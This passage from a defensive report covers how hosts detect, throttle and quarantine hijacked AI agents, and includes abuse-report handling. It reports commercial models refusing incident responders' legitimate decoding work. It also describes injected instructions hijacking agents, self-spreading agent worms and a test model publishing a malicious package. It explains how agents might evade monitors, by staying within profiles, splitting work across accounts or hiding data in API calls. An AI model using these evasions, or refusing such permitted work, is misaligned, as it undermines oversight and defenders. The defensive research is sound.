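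Hugging Face's investigation was much larger. Its staff matched the agents' logs from the launchpad with the company's own logs. The part of its timeline that Schneier reproduces groups the 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. Investigators also had to decode many of the agents' programs, which the agents had split up and encrypted.

The commercial models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on their own servers and used it to help decode the programs, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also avoided sending the credentials in the logs outside the company.

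A hosting provider investigating an agent could easily run into the same refusals. Hugging Face advises having a suitable model tested and ready before an incident. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, recommends a government strategy for giving defenders special access to restricted models. It also proposes an exchange in which the major model companies and cloud providers would work together to detect attacking agents. This exchange could give a host a second, independent signal, because the model company sees the agent's requests while the host sees its traffic.

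### The AEGIS experiment

A hijacked agent may show none of the signals visible from outside. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, warns that one poisoned source can turn a trusted agent against its owner's internal network, and recommends monitoring behaviour in real time. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system, AEGIS, for computing clusters shared by research institutions.

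AEGIS starts from a profile of what the agent's task requires: which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, how much data it may send and whether it may share data with other agents. The operator ties the profile to one job. A monitoring program on the machine then records the job's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or making a connection. Every second, the program sends a signed summary to a central checker, which compares the summary with the profile. Anything outside the profile counts as a violation, so AEGIS doesn't need to recognise an attack.

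AEGIS detected each of four staged attacks in three of three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. Three of the attacks used instructions hidden in a shared data file, left in a temporary folder used by several jobs, or supplied through a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to smuggle data out.

That delay comes mostly from the reporting schedule. The researchers launched the attacks about halfway through a one-second interval, so the next summary was half a second away. With summaries every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds. The agents sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, enough for a password or an access key.

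AEGIS has four levels of response. It limits the job's processor and memory use for a minor violation, removes its access to shared storage for a moderate one, and pauses the job for a severe one. For a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the credentials. The 500 milliseconds cover only detection, so each response takes additional time.

In a separate simulation, the researchers replayed the four attacks against simpler defences. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two. Analysing each agent separately caught none. AEGIS found the two cooperating agents partly because it detected one reading from a place where the other had just written, which only an operator watching both agents can see.

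### What the customer would have to accept

A hosting provider would need the customer's cooperation to run such a system. The customer would have to describe the agent's task in enough detail to set limits, and update the description whenever the task changed. They would also have to let the provider see file names, program launches and destinations. An optional part of AEGIS also reads content, searching tool outputs and messages between agents for known attack text. The customer would have to accept that software may pause a job or revoke a credential before a person reviews the case. A fair contract would state which violations lead to which step, how long the provider keeps the records, and how to dispute a mistake.

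Providers might detect compromised agents better by reading more of the content. After the July incident, OpenAI gave recorded runs to a model that reviews an agent's risky tool calls before they take effect, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous calls. A host would need the customer's permission to inspect tool calls this way. The test also used runs already known to be bad, so it didn't measure how often the model would raise false alarms.

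Li and colleagues consider AEGIS most useful where the operator controls how jobs start and stop. Agent platforms and sandboxes come close to this. AEGIS assumes that the core of the operating system and the monitor are both intact, but on a rented virtual server, the customer can usually remove the monitor, as can an intruder who takes over the server. Trend Micro's *Cryptojacking attacks target Alibaba ECS instances* describes attackers who tried to uninstall the security software that Alibaba puts on its servers. Some of their malware also blocked incoming traffic from Alibaba's internal addresses.

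The laboratory results do not fully show how AEGIS would perform in a public cloud. The researchers measured the 500-millisecond delays on one machine, against attacks they had designed. An attacker who knew the profile could try to stay within it, for example by sending stolen data through a site the agent is allowed to use, as the July agents did with Hugging Face. Customers in a hurry would probably also write looser profiles than researchers do, and AEGIS does not count anything a profile permits as a violation.

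The biggest gap in the evidence concerns false alarms. AEGIS raised none in 42 harmless actions across six simulated workflows. Even if those actions were a random sample of what customers do, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 7% per action. That is 70 times the rate in the example of 1,000,000 workloads, where most alarms were already false. A provider could get a better estimate by running the monitor in alert-only mode on consenting customers' agents for several months and having staff check what it flagged.

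## Reports from outside and the work of the abuse desk

The victim of an attack often notices it before the hosting provider does and complains to the provider's abuse desk, the team that handles reports of harmful activity by customers. A complaint also helps confirm the provider's own alarms, because it comes from a different source. For example, an authorised security test may set off a port-sweep alarm, but the owner of the tested machines is unlikely to complain.

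The abuse desk's main difficulty is the volume of reports. Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues estimated in *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (2017) that an average-sized provider can easily receive thousands a day, on everything from break-ins to copyright.

### One report from arrival to closure

Suppose that at 02:10 on a Saturday, an agent on a rented virtual server starts guessing passwords on a school's remote-login machine. At 02:40 the school's monitoring software looks up the attacking IP address in WHOIS, the public register of who holds which addresses, and emails a report to the host's abuse contact.

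M3AAWG's 2015 hosting guide tells providers to publish such a contact, offer other channels such as a telephone line, and monitor them all constantly. An automatic reply should give the school a ticket number. The ticket system should group reports about the same problem, because one attack can produce a great many. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analysed the records of a Dutch host and found a single customer notice that covered 1,575 automated spam reports from one day.

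Staff then check the evidence by reading the school's log lines and looking for the same connections in the provider's own traffic records. If the complaint is about a phishing page, they open the page.

Next they work out which customer was using the address at the time. Cloud addresses pass from one customer to another, so the provider needs a history of assignments, and the report must give an exact time and time zone. An error of one hour could implicate the previous renter. Where several customers share an address, staff also need the port number the connection came from. Bijmans and colleagues linked 86% of the Dutch host's reports to a customer, although they had to piece together old assignments from device logs and contracts.

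The desk then decides how urgent the case is. M3AAWG's priority table has five levels, with password guessing in the middle, below botnet control servers and data theft, and port scanning at the bottom. This ranking can understate the danger of a compromised agent, whose first visible act may be a port scan hours before it reaches a database. M3AAWG does tell staff to adjust the priority case by case, and a second low-priority report about the same workload would be a good reason to raise it.

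The customer now gets a notice that explains the problem, the contract term it breaches and how to fix it. M3AAWG says to allow time for the repair but doesn't say how much. One host studied in *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites* (Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon, 2013) gave its customer 24 hours to reply before suspension.

If the customer does nothing, M3AAWG recommends first removing part of the service, such as the ability to send email. It recommends terminating service only if the customer stays unresponsive and the abuse continues. Before closing the ticket, staff confirm that the problem is gone and, if necessary, tell the school.

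If the host in this example has no weekend staff, nobody will read the report until Monday at 09:00, more than two days after it arrived.

### What a usable report contains

A report about an attack should give the source address, the time and time zone, the target's address and port, the kind of activity, and supporting log lines. It should also state whether the attack is still going on and whom to contact with questions. *Top 10 reasons why hosting providers should report attacks*, published by Abusix, which sells abuse-desk software, adds that reporters should use a standard format and send the report while the abuse is still active.

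The Abuse Reporting Format, or ARF, is an internet standard for complaints about email. An ARF report is an email with three parts: an explanation for a human reader, a block of labelled fields for software, and a copy of the offending message or its headers. The fields give the type of complaint and can include the address that sent the message and the time it arrived. X-ARF applies the same idea to other kinds of abuse, such as password guessing and phishing pages. Its structured block gives the category, source and time, and the reporter can attach log excerpts. With either format, software can open a ticket and look up the customer before anyone reads the complaint.

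M3AAWG recommends ARF for automated reports but does not mention X-ARF, which would suit most attacks by agents better. Reporters also have to deal with each host's own procedures. abuse.ch (2018), a project that tracks malware, listed some of the replies it received, including a request to choose an option from a menu and a message headed "Support Ticket Not Opened". The project thought wider use of ARF might solve some of these problems.

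### How many reports lead to action

The most detailed record of an abuse desk's work comes from a host with a bad reputation. Dutch investigators raided the host in 2020 and copied its records, which gave Bijmans and colleagues 1.3 million abuse reports from nine years. The host notified the customer in only 2.6% of cases, and doing so took a median of 48 hours.

| Type of abuse | M3AAWG priority | Reports that led to a notice | Median time to notice |
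|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material, other harmful content | Critical | 45.6% | Under an hour |
| Botnet control servers, floods of traffic | High | 11.1% | 27.5 hours |
| Malware, phishing, password guessing | Medium | 8.6% | 67.7 hours |
| Spam | Low | 19.0% | 34.0 hours |
| Port scanning, comment spam | Very low | 3.9% | 46.6 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | Varies | 0.4% | 123.7 hours |

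Copyright complaints make up 77% of the reports and pull the overall rate down. Without them, it is 9.7%. The company passed on spam complaints more than twice as often as complaints about malware and password guessing, the reverse of M3AAWG's order. Bijmans and colleagues attribute this to the pressure behind the reports. The company responded to blocklists, police inquiries and threats from other networks to disconnect it, all of which could hurt its business. It largely ignored individuals, and one of its mail folders, labelled "Ignore", held nearly 30,000 messages.

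These rates are probably much lower than a conscientious provider's. The times also understate how long containment took, because they end when the company notified the customer, and the abuse could continue after that.

*Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with staff at more ordinary companies, 24 hosts and web agencies in eleven countries. Most said they routinely handled notices about vulnerable or abused websites. They would remove a phishing page or malware but regarded the weakness that let the attacker in as the customer's responsibility. Low fees and the number of break-ins each day also discouraged them from doing more. A host with the same attitude might stop an agent's attack but leave in place the exposed key or planted instruction that caused it.

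Network operators disagree about how useful abuse mailboxes are. In April, Li (2026) asked a North American operators' mailing list about them in *Survey on IP Address Abuse Reporting Practices and Managements*. One member replied that most abuse mailboxes fill with so much rubbish that companies stop reading them properly, while another said they received only a message or two a month and answered them. Li's team at Virginia Tech is also running a randomised trial with several thousand reports, which should show how results vary with the type of provider and who receives the report.

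M3AAWG does not appear to have revised its guide, since Bijmans and colleagues still used the 2015 priorities in their 2026 paper. The law has changed more, because the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires hosts to have a procedure for receiving and acting on notices of illegal content. It also requires online platforms to prioritise notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national authority has approved. M3AAWG had already suggested handling reports from reliable reporters faster, as a voluntary measure.

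### Whether notices speed up repairs

Most experiments on this question are about infected websites, and the best-known ones are more than ten years old. In late 2011, Vasek and Moore sent notices about some of the websites that volunteers had reported for spreading malware and left the others as a comparison group (*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, 2012). After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those with none. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Notices with minimal detail had about the same effect as no notice, and a second notice from another source did not help.

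*Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) is a larger study, covering 760,935 website hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. It compared the ways Google alerted site owners. When Google only marked a site as hacked in its search results, 43% of owners cleaned up. The rate was 55% when browsers also showed a warning, and over 75% when Google sent direct messages to owners registered with it. The study had no true control group, and registered owners are probably more attentive than others. The researchers partly allowed for that difference by comparing registered owners who received an alert with registered owners who did not.

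Within 30 days, attackers had hijacked 12% of the cleaned sites again, which suggests that many owners had removed the malicious content without closing the way in. An abuse desk can make the same mistake with a compromised agent if it closes the ticket as soon as the abusive traffic stops.

Who sends a report seems to matter less than how detailed it is. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, a randomised trial from the same period, sent reports in the name of an individual, a university and an anti-malware organisation. According to Li and colleagues, in a first round of 60 sites, 81% were cleaned up after reports from the organisation and 70% after reports from the individual, but a second round of 180 sites did not repeat the result. The Dutch host did treat reporters differently, perhaps because some of them could threaten its business.

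*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) also finds that reporting has an effect. The study selected 1,545 contact addresses in December 2022 for reports about malicious PDF files. After 30 days, the group that received the reports had removed significantly more of the files than the control group. However, Stivala and colleagues put the usual repair rate after notices of web vulnerabilities at only 20 to 30%.

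A good notice makes a repair more likely, but even in the best result, from Vasek and Moore's trial, two-thirds of the sites were still infected after a day. An agent that finishes within hours would be done before most owners responded.

### False and malicious reports

Canali and colleagues tested how hosts respond to true and false complaints. They opened five accounts at each of 22 shared web hosts, put up deliberately vulnerable sites and attacked them repeatedly. Only one host warned them of a compromise in the first 25 days, and it took 17 days to do so. They then began sending daily complaints about a phishing kit and malware that were actually on the sites. Half of the hosts never replied, and seven of the other 11 answered the same day or the next.

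Hosts usually suspended the account, though some removed only the harmful files. One deleted all the customer's files, including the clean ones. Within a few hours, three companies that seemed to share support staff closed every account the researchers held with them, including accounts nobody had complained about.

The false complaints went to the other 19 hosts. One said that a site offended the writer's religious views, and another that a site was hosting a phishing page. Both sites contained only news headlines and a picture. Three hosts acted against a clean site. One suspended the account the same day, one deleted all the pages, and one reset the password and disabled the home page and the picture. Two more threatened suspension but did not follow through. Only a few replied that they had looked and found nothing wrong. Nine did not respond, which left the clean sites up, but most of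 them had ignored the true complaints too.

The researchers needed only one email to make a false complaint. A business rival or an extortionist could do the same, and language models have made it easy to add convincing detail. Attackers can also forge the source address on some kinds of traffic, so that the victims complain about an innocent machine. Honest reporters also make mistakes, especially when software decides what counts as abuse. Jhaveri and colleagues, for example, mention takedown requests sent to printers.

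### Suspend first or verify first

Ahosting's *How to Handle an Abuse Report or Compromised Client Site*, a help page for people who resell its hosting, argues for suspending a site immediately when a report describes active harm. Spam from one site hurts mail delivery for other sites on the same server, and the damage grows while staff investigate. Ahosting also considers most reports accurate, because they come from automated systems that detected the traffic. The page says that a suspension takes one click to reverse, whereas getting a server's address off a blocklist takes days.

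M3AAWG's procedure starts by confirming the complaint, and Canali and colleagues' false complaints show why this step is needed. Ahosting gives no figures for the accuracy of reports. Restoring the service with a click also doesn't recover the orders a shop lost in the meantime, and customers may wait a long time for someone to click, as DigitalOcean's slow appeals have shown.

The speed of agents strengthens the case for suspending first. The fastest attacks described earlier took from less than an hour to about seven hours, so all of them would have finished before a 24-hour deadline. But if providers suspended on every report, anyone who can send an email could take a customer offline.

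Much of this conflict comes from leaving verification to a person, who needs time to investigate. The provider already has records of the server's traffic, and software can compare them with a report in minutes. In the school's case, the software would look for repeated connections from that server to the school's login port after 02:10. If it found them, it could block that traffic immediately and leave the rest for a person to review. If it found none, it could leave the server running and ask the school for more evidence.

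The table shows how four practices would work if the attack in the example lasted six hours, until 08:10. The times are illustrative.

| Practice | When the attack stops | What a false report does |
|---|---|---|
| Staff verify on Monday morning | 08:10, when the agent has finished | Little, apart from staff time |
| Notify the customer and allow 24 hours | 08:10, unless the customer acts sooner | Worries the customer |
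| Suspend on receipt | 02:40 | Takes the customer offline until someone reverses it |
| Compare traffic records, then block the matching traffic | About 02:50 | Usually nothing |

Comparing records takes about ten minutes in this example, but it protects innocent customers from most false reports. The customer's deadline then applies only to repairing the server, since the attack has already stopped.

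This check confirms that a connection took place, but not that it was hostile. An agent that sends stolen files to an ordinary storage service over an encrypted connection looks much like a customer making a backup. A malicious reporter could also lure a browsing agent to their own website and then complain about the visit, so a handful of web connections should count for much less than thousands of login attempts. The provider shouldn't insist on a second complaint. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a comparison of 25 blocklists in which more than 99% of the abused addresses and sites appeared on only one list, so supporting evidence will usually have to come from the provider's own records.

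Even a host that acts immediately depends on the victim to notice the attack and report it quickly. In one email that Bijmans and colleagues found, the Dutch host asked someone who had reported abuse to telephone about urgent cases, because staff had noticed the written report nine hours late. A telephone line that someone answers at night may do more to contain agents than a better reporting form.

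### What a report about an agent should add

People who report an agent should explain why they think an agent is involved and, if they can, identify who gave it the task. The account holder may be an agency that runs agents for several clients, and only the client who assigned the task may be able to withdraw it. Some automated visitors include a contact address in their web requests. If there is no address, the provider has to ask the account holder.

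The report should name the company running the model, if the reporter has evidence of which company it is, and include any session or request number so that the company can find the agent in its records. Most victims won't know which company it is. The host may be able to identify it from the server's outgoing connections, unless the agent reaches the model through a relay or runs a copy on the server itself. An agent's own statement about which model it uses is weak evidence, since the model can be wrong and an attacker can instruct it to give a false answer.

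Details of any stolen credentials are more useful. The reporter should say which company issued each one, which account it opens and when the agent used it. The reporter shouldn't email the full key to an abuse desk, where many people may read it. The issuer can usually find the key from a few of its characters or a fingerprint computed from it. In July, details like these connected the investigations at OpenAI and Hugging Face. If the storage company had promptly received a report naming the account, it could have frozen the agents' files several days before OpenAI traced them.

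There does not seem to be an established standard for reporting these details. ARF and X-ARF predate hosted AI agents, but both allow extensions, so an industry group could add fields for the task's owner, the model company and the affected credentials without designing a new format. Until then, reporters have to put this information in the free text. An abuse desk that uses a language model to read that text needs to limit what the model can do by itself, because anyone can write to an abuse address and could include instructions to suspend a rival's account.

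## Throttling: slowing an agent without stopping it

When a provider has inconclusive evidence that a workload is compromised, it can slow the workload instead of cutting it off. Throttling limits how fast the workload can connect, send data or compute. A customer throttled by mistake usually still has a working service, though a slower one.

### The limits a provider can set

| Limit | Where the provider enforces it | What it slows |
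|---|---|---|
| New connections per second | Firewall or virtual switch on the physical machine | Scanning, mass break-in attempts |
| Bandwidth | The workload's network interface, or a dedicated server's switch port | Floods of traffic, bulk copying |
| Outgoing mail | The provider's mail relay, or a filter on the mail port | Spam, phishing messages |
| Processor share | The software that divides the physical machine among tenants | Cryptomining, password cracking |
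| Calls to the management interface | The interface itself, by credential or account | A thief exploring an account |
| Number of new machines | The account's quota | Mining or attacks on rented machines |

Most of these limits work from outside the customer's operating system, so an intruder who takes over a virtual server cannot remove them. On a dedicated server, the customer controls the processor, so the provider has mainly the network limits to use.

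The provider also has to decide whether each limit applies to a single sandbox or to the whole account. If a Cloudflare customer ran the maximum of 15,000 small sandboxes and each could open one new connection a second, the account could open 15,000 a second. A limit on the whole account would prevent this, but if the account belonged to an agency, its clients would have to share one allowance.

### The virus throttle

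The best-known limit on new connections dates from 2002, when Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses*, proposed it as a defence against computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. An infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, turned the idea into working software, which handles each outgoing connection as follows:

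1. If the destination is on a list of up to five recent destinations, the connection passes immediately.
2. If the destination is new and the list has room, the throttle adds it to the list and lets the connection pass.
3. If the list is full, the connection waits in a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the head of the queue, plus any others waiting for the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest one on the list. If nothing is waiting, the throttle removes the oldest entry from a full list, which makes room for one new destination.
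5. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections from the machine.

The last step uses the queue to raise an alarm as well as to delay connections. In the traffic the researchers observed, an ordinary user's queue rarely held more than a handful of connections.

Suppose a hijacked agent tries 200 new addresses a second. The throttle lets the first five connections through, then queues the rest and releases one a second. The queue grows by 199 a second, so it reaches 100 in about half a second, and the throttle then blocks everything. Without that final block, the agent could still try one new address a second, but it would need more than 18 hours to try the 65,536 addresses of a medium-sized network, compared with five and a half minutes unthrottled.

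Twycross and Williamson's measurements roughly match this arithmetic at low speeds. Their throttle stopped a test worm that made 20 attempts a second after 5.4 seconds and five connections. When the test worm made 200 attempts a second, the throttle stopped it in only 0.02 seconds, perhaps because the attempts came in bursts. It stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, after one connection. The infected Windows system ran inside a virtual machine and the throttle ran in the Linux system underneath, much as it would at a hosting provider.

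The throttle would barely slow an ordinary web server, because visitors open most of the server's connections and the throttle counts only outgoing ones. The server's own connections go mainly to the same few machines, such as a database and a payment service. If it contacted eight unfamiliar services at once with an empty list, five connections would pass without delay and the other three would wait one, two and three seconds. But a server that notified 500 customers' machines at midnight would fill the queue almost immediately, and the throttle would then block its new connections, including those to its own database.

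The throttle lets repeat connections pass freely, so it would not slow an agent guessing passwords on a single school's login machine. To slow that agent, the provider needs a separate limit on repeated connections to login ports. The throttle also would not slow an agent that sends all its traffic through one relay, because that traffic appears to have only one destination.

### How slowing an infection changes its growth

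If compromised machines go on to compromise others, a standard equation from epidemiology describes the spread:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, t is time and N is the number of vulnerable machines, infected or not. The contact rate b is the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per hour. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that are still uninfected. While that share is close to one, growth is exponential and the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 ÷ b (about 0.69 ÷ b) hours. Cutting b to a tenth makes the doubling time ten times as long.

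*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) applies this equation to Code-Red, a worm that in 2001 infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. It assumes that each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second out of 2³² possible addresses. This gives b = 10 × 360,000 ÷ 2³² ≈ 0.00084 a second, or about three an hour, and a doubling time of 14 minutes. Starting from one machine, the worm would infect half of the vulnerable machines in a little over four hours. If each infected machine tried only one address a second, reaching half would take about 42 hours.

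This assumes that every vulnerable machine has a throttle. The next table shows the doubling time if only some do, assuming that each throttle cuts a machine's rate to a tenth and that the worm infects throttled and unthrottled machines equally often.

| Share of vulnerable machines with a throttle | Average b per hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 14 minutes |
| 5% | 2.9 | 14 minutes |
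| 50% | 1.7 | 25 minutes |
| 75% | 1.0 | 42 minutes |
| All | 0.3 | 2 hours 18 minutes |

A provider that throttles 5% of the vulnerable machines would barely affect the outbreak, although its own customers' machines would attack far fewer outsiders. Twycross and Williamson saw a similar pattern when they released the Nimda worm on a network of 16 machines. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to how long the worm took to infect all 16, which was about 20 minutes. With three-quarters throttled, it infected only about half of the machines in that time, and with all of them throttled, it did not spread.

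### How quickly and widely containment must act

Throttling also gives the provider more time to take stronger measures. Moore and colleagues simulated two of these. In the first, every network blocks each infected machine's address after a fixed reaction time. At Code-Red's speed, this kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over a day only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. That limit follows from the equation, in which an infected machine reaches a new victim every 1/b hours, or about 20 minutes. If networks block each machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. A throttle that cut the rate to a tenth would extend the deadline to more than three hours.

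The other measure was a filter that recognises the worm's data and drops it wherever it comes from. One detection protects everyone, so reacting within two hours was enough to achieve the same result. The deadlines are much shorter for faster worms. At 100 attempts a second, holding infections to 10% required blocking addresses within three minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to start within two minutes.

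These deadlines assume that every network takes part, and coverage mattered as much as speed. When the 100 best-connected networks filtered traffic, they covered almost all the paths between vulnerable machines. A worm making 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18% of those machines through the few open paths, however fast the filters reacted. Filters at the edges of half of all customer networks could not even hold Code-Red to 10% of vulnerable machines.

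For AI agents, the shorter deadlines for blocking addresses are probably the better guide. Filtering works when every copy of a worm sends the same data, but an agent can write a new attack for each target. Moore and colleagues note that filtering does no better than address blocking if each infected machine needs its own signature.

### What throttling does to an agent

Rate limits work best when the harm depends on volume. An agent limited to 100 emails an hour can send little spam, and one mining cryptocurrency with a tenth of the processor earns roughly a tenth as much. Cutting an agent's bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 10 megabits a second increases the time it needs to copy a terabyte of customer records from just over two hours to more than nine days, which gives someone time to notice.

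The same bandwidth limit does little to protect small, valuable files. At 10 megabits a second, the 731-megabyte file that the July agents copied would take about ten minutes to transfer, but a 50-kilobyte list of passwords would take a fraction of a second. Processor limits, which Li and colleagues use as AEGIS's mildest response, also do little to slow an agent whose model runs elsewhere, because it needs little local computing power.

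Sometimes an agent can do damage with a single well-chosen action. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recounts a security test at Anthropic in which a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. No plausible limit on the model's connections would have helped, because it had to upload the package only once.

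The July intrusion was also slow compared with a worm. Even on the busiest day, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. Some actions surely opened several connections, and a port sweep would have triggered the throttle, but much of the work would have stayed within a limit of one new destination a second.

A limit on management calls is more useful for detecting an attack than for slowing it. At five calls a second, the burst of 56 calls that Elastic recorded would have taken 11 seconds instead of 141 milliseconds, which would hardly have hindered the thief, but the backlog could have alerted the provider.

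An agent can also stay below a limit by dividing its work among several accounts. Twenty accounts that each open one new connection a second can open 20 a second in total. The July agents used four outside accounts at different companies, and a limit at one company did not cover activity at the others. If the provider links accounts by payment card or shared credentials, it can apply one limit to the group, although this could slow unrelated customers linked by mistake.

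Traffic to well-known services is even harder to limit. Li and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent can hide stolen data in its encrypted calls to the company that runs its model. The agent makes these calls all day, so the company's servers are always on the list of recent destinations. A host could limit the volume of calls, but the agent also needs them for its legitimate work.

### Slowing spread between agents

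Agents can infect one another without breaking into any machine. One agent reads a message or file containing planted instructions, saves them in its memory or settings, and later passes them to another agent. The contact rate depends on how many other agents an infected agent reaches and how often they adopt the instructions.

*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw in 2,250 trials with five models. The attack succeeded 84% of the time on the most susceptible model and 40% on the most resistant. If each infected agent contacted five others per cycle of interaction, it would infect an average of 4.2 or 2.0 of them, so the attack would spread even among the most resistant agents. *AgentWorm* also projected the spread among 40,000 agents whose operators cleaned half of the infected ones every cycle. At average susceptibility, the infection died out when each agent made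 one contact per cycle but persisted with two or more. The projection assumes a uniform network, but it suggests that limiting contacts could determine whether an infection dies out when operators also clean infected agents quickly.

*AgentWorm* also tested OpenClaw's own controls. Restricting which commands an agent could run stopped the harmful commands but left the spread almost unchanged. Running the agent's tools in a temporary container, which discards changes to its settings, stopped the spread.

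A host that manages its customers' agents could also slow an attack by waking them less often. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), planted instructions spread across three agent frameworks without human help, and the interval between scheduled wake-ups was the main limit on speed. Lengthening OpenClaw's default interval from 30 minutes to five hours could slow that kind of spread about tenfold, though the customer's assistant would also take longer to notice a new email. Disabling messages between agents stopped the spread in one framework but also prevented legitimate cooperation.

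A service that relays an agent's messages is a convenient place to limit its contacts. *Virus throttling for instant messaging*, an older study of worms that spread through people's contact lists, found that throttling would greatly reduce the worms' effects and be relatively easy to add at the messaging server. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, lists a cap on the number of recipients among its defences against agent worms. It cautions that these defences make each transmission less likely to succeed but do not rule it out.

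The shape of the network may also slow an infection. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the infected agent spread an idea much less successfully when it had to go through one intermediary than when it could message the whole team. But the researchers had developed those messages for the fully connected team, so an attacker who prepared for the intermediary might do better. In that study, a brief warning in the agents' instructions gave almost complete protection. *AgentWorm* found warnings much weaker: the most specific one cut the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. In many of those cases, the planted instructions were already in the same trusted file as the warning.

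Message limits do little when people spread the infection by sharing files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated assistants that never contacted each other but read and wrote files that their users exchanged. In groups of 30, the attack reached 60% to 100% of the assistants, depending on the model and the run. It spread at a steady rate of about one assistant every two time steps, because assistants only occasionally opened an infected file. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while one widely read file caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Checking the most widely shared files would probably limit this kind of attack more than slowing every assistant. The main version of the attack also sent each new file to an outside server, and a list of permitted destinations would have blocked those transfers.

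An AI-driven worm may spread too slowly for a connection limit to matter. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that devises a separate attack for each target. Over seven days on a deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20, or about one every eight hours. Williamson's throttle would have let one infected machine contact all the others within half a minute. The worm ran its model on graphics processors in the machines it had taken over. A hosting provider could limit the use of those processors, but it would first have to distinguish the worm's model from a customer's.

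### The cost to honest customers

Early evidence suggested that the virus throttle had few side effects. Researchers who installed it reported no slowdown, and when Twycross and Williamson replayed recorded traffic from their company's network, the throttle flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm. But that evidence came from one company's network more than 20 years ago. A modern web page can load material from dozens of addresses, and an agent researching a question may open many sites in a minute. A provider would need to base its limits on its own customers' recent traffic.

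Crawlers, newsletter senders and services that notify many customers at once will exceed almost any limit low enough to slow a scan. Delaying their connections disrupts them less than refusing them, unless the delay is too long. At one connection per second, the last of 100 queued connections waits 100 seconds, and many programs give up before then. A waiting program may also retry, and the throttle counts each retry, so the delay can make the queue longer.

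A burst allowance helps customers who are busy only occasionally. Suppose a provider limits a workload to one new connection a second but lets unused connections accumulate, up to 600. A server that notifies 500 machines at midnight could then contact them all at once. An agent scanning 200 addresses a second would use up the allowance in three seconds and drop to one a second, but it would already have reached about 600 addresses.

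Customers whose usage is always high need an exemption from the limits, and a narrow one is safer. A crawler may need thousands of new web connections a minute but has no reason to contact strangers' databases, so the provider can raise its limit for web ports alone. A company preparing for a sale could get extra machines for a week. The provider should set a higher alarm threshold for these customers rather than switch the alarm off, because anyone who hijacks an account inherits its exemptions, and long-standing customers with legitimate services are likely to have the most generous ones.

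## Quarantining one workload or credential

A rate limit does little against an agent that needs only one upload or one stolen password. With stronger evidence, a provider can quarantine the workload, cutting it off from most of what it can reach while keeping its data and leaving the rest of the customer's account running. It can also quarantine a credential by removing some of its permissions. Either step may be a mistake, so the provider must be able to undo it.

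### Isolating a workload step by step

Cloud companies publish isolation procedures mainly for customers who need to isolate their own machines, but a host can take most of the same steps from outside. Suppose an agent on a rented virtual server has started breaking into strangers' databases. The host would:

1. Record the server's network rules, addresses, disks and attached credentials, and protect the server against accidental deletion.
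2. Take the server out of any group that starts and deletes machines automatically.
3. Block traffic in both directions, except to a repair channel.
4. Close the connections that are already open.
5. Withdraw the credentials the server holds.
6. Pause the server, or copy its disk and, if possible, its memory.
7. Move other workloads off the physical machine if the agent may have compromised that too.

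AWS offers its customers a script that automates several of these steps. AWS re:Post's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook* describes it as a quick, reversible way to isolate a server while preserving its contents. But AWS warns on the script's reference page that restoring the original settings may fail and leave the server in an inconsistent state. By default the script only reports what it would do, and AWS recommends testing it away from live systems first.

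The second step is easy to forget. Many customers run groups of identical servers that grow and shrink with demand. If an isolated server stops answering health checks, the group may delete it and its evidence, then start a replacement from the same template. If the template contains the planted instructions, the replacement will start attacking too. AWS's script puts the server on standby within its group. The workflow in Serverless Land's *EC2 Instance Isolation* removes it from the group, which also stops visitors' requests from reaching it. The customer's other servers can then keep serving visitors.

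The repair channel lets the owner or an investigator reach the server, as DigitalOcean's recovery console does. AWS advises allowing traffic only to and from specific addresses. Alert Logic, a security company, tells customers to create a new set of network rules for the isolated server rather than edit the existing set, because other servers may share it and would lose their connections too.

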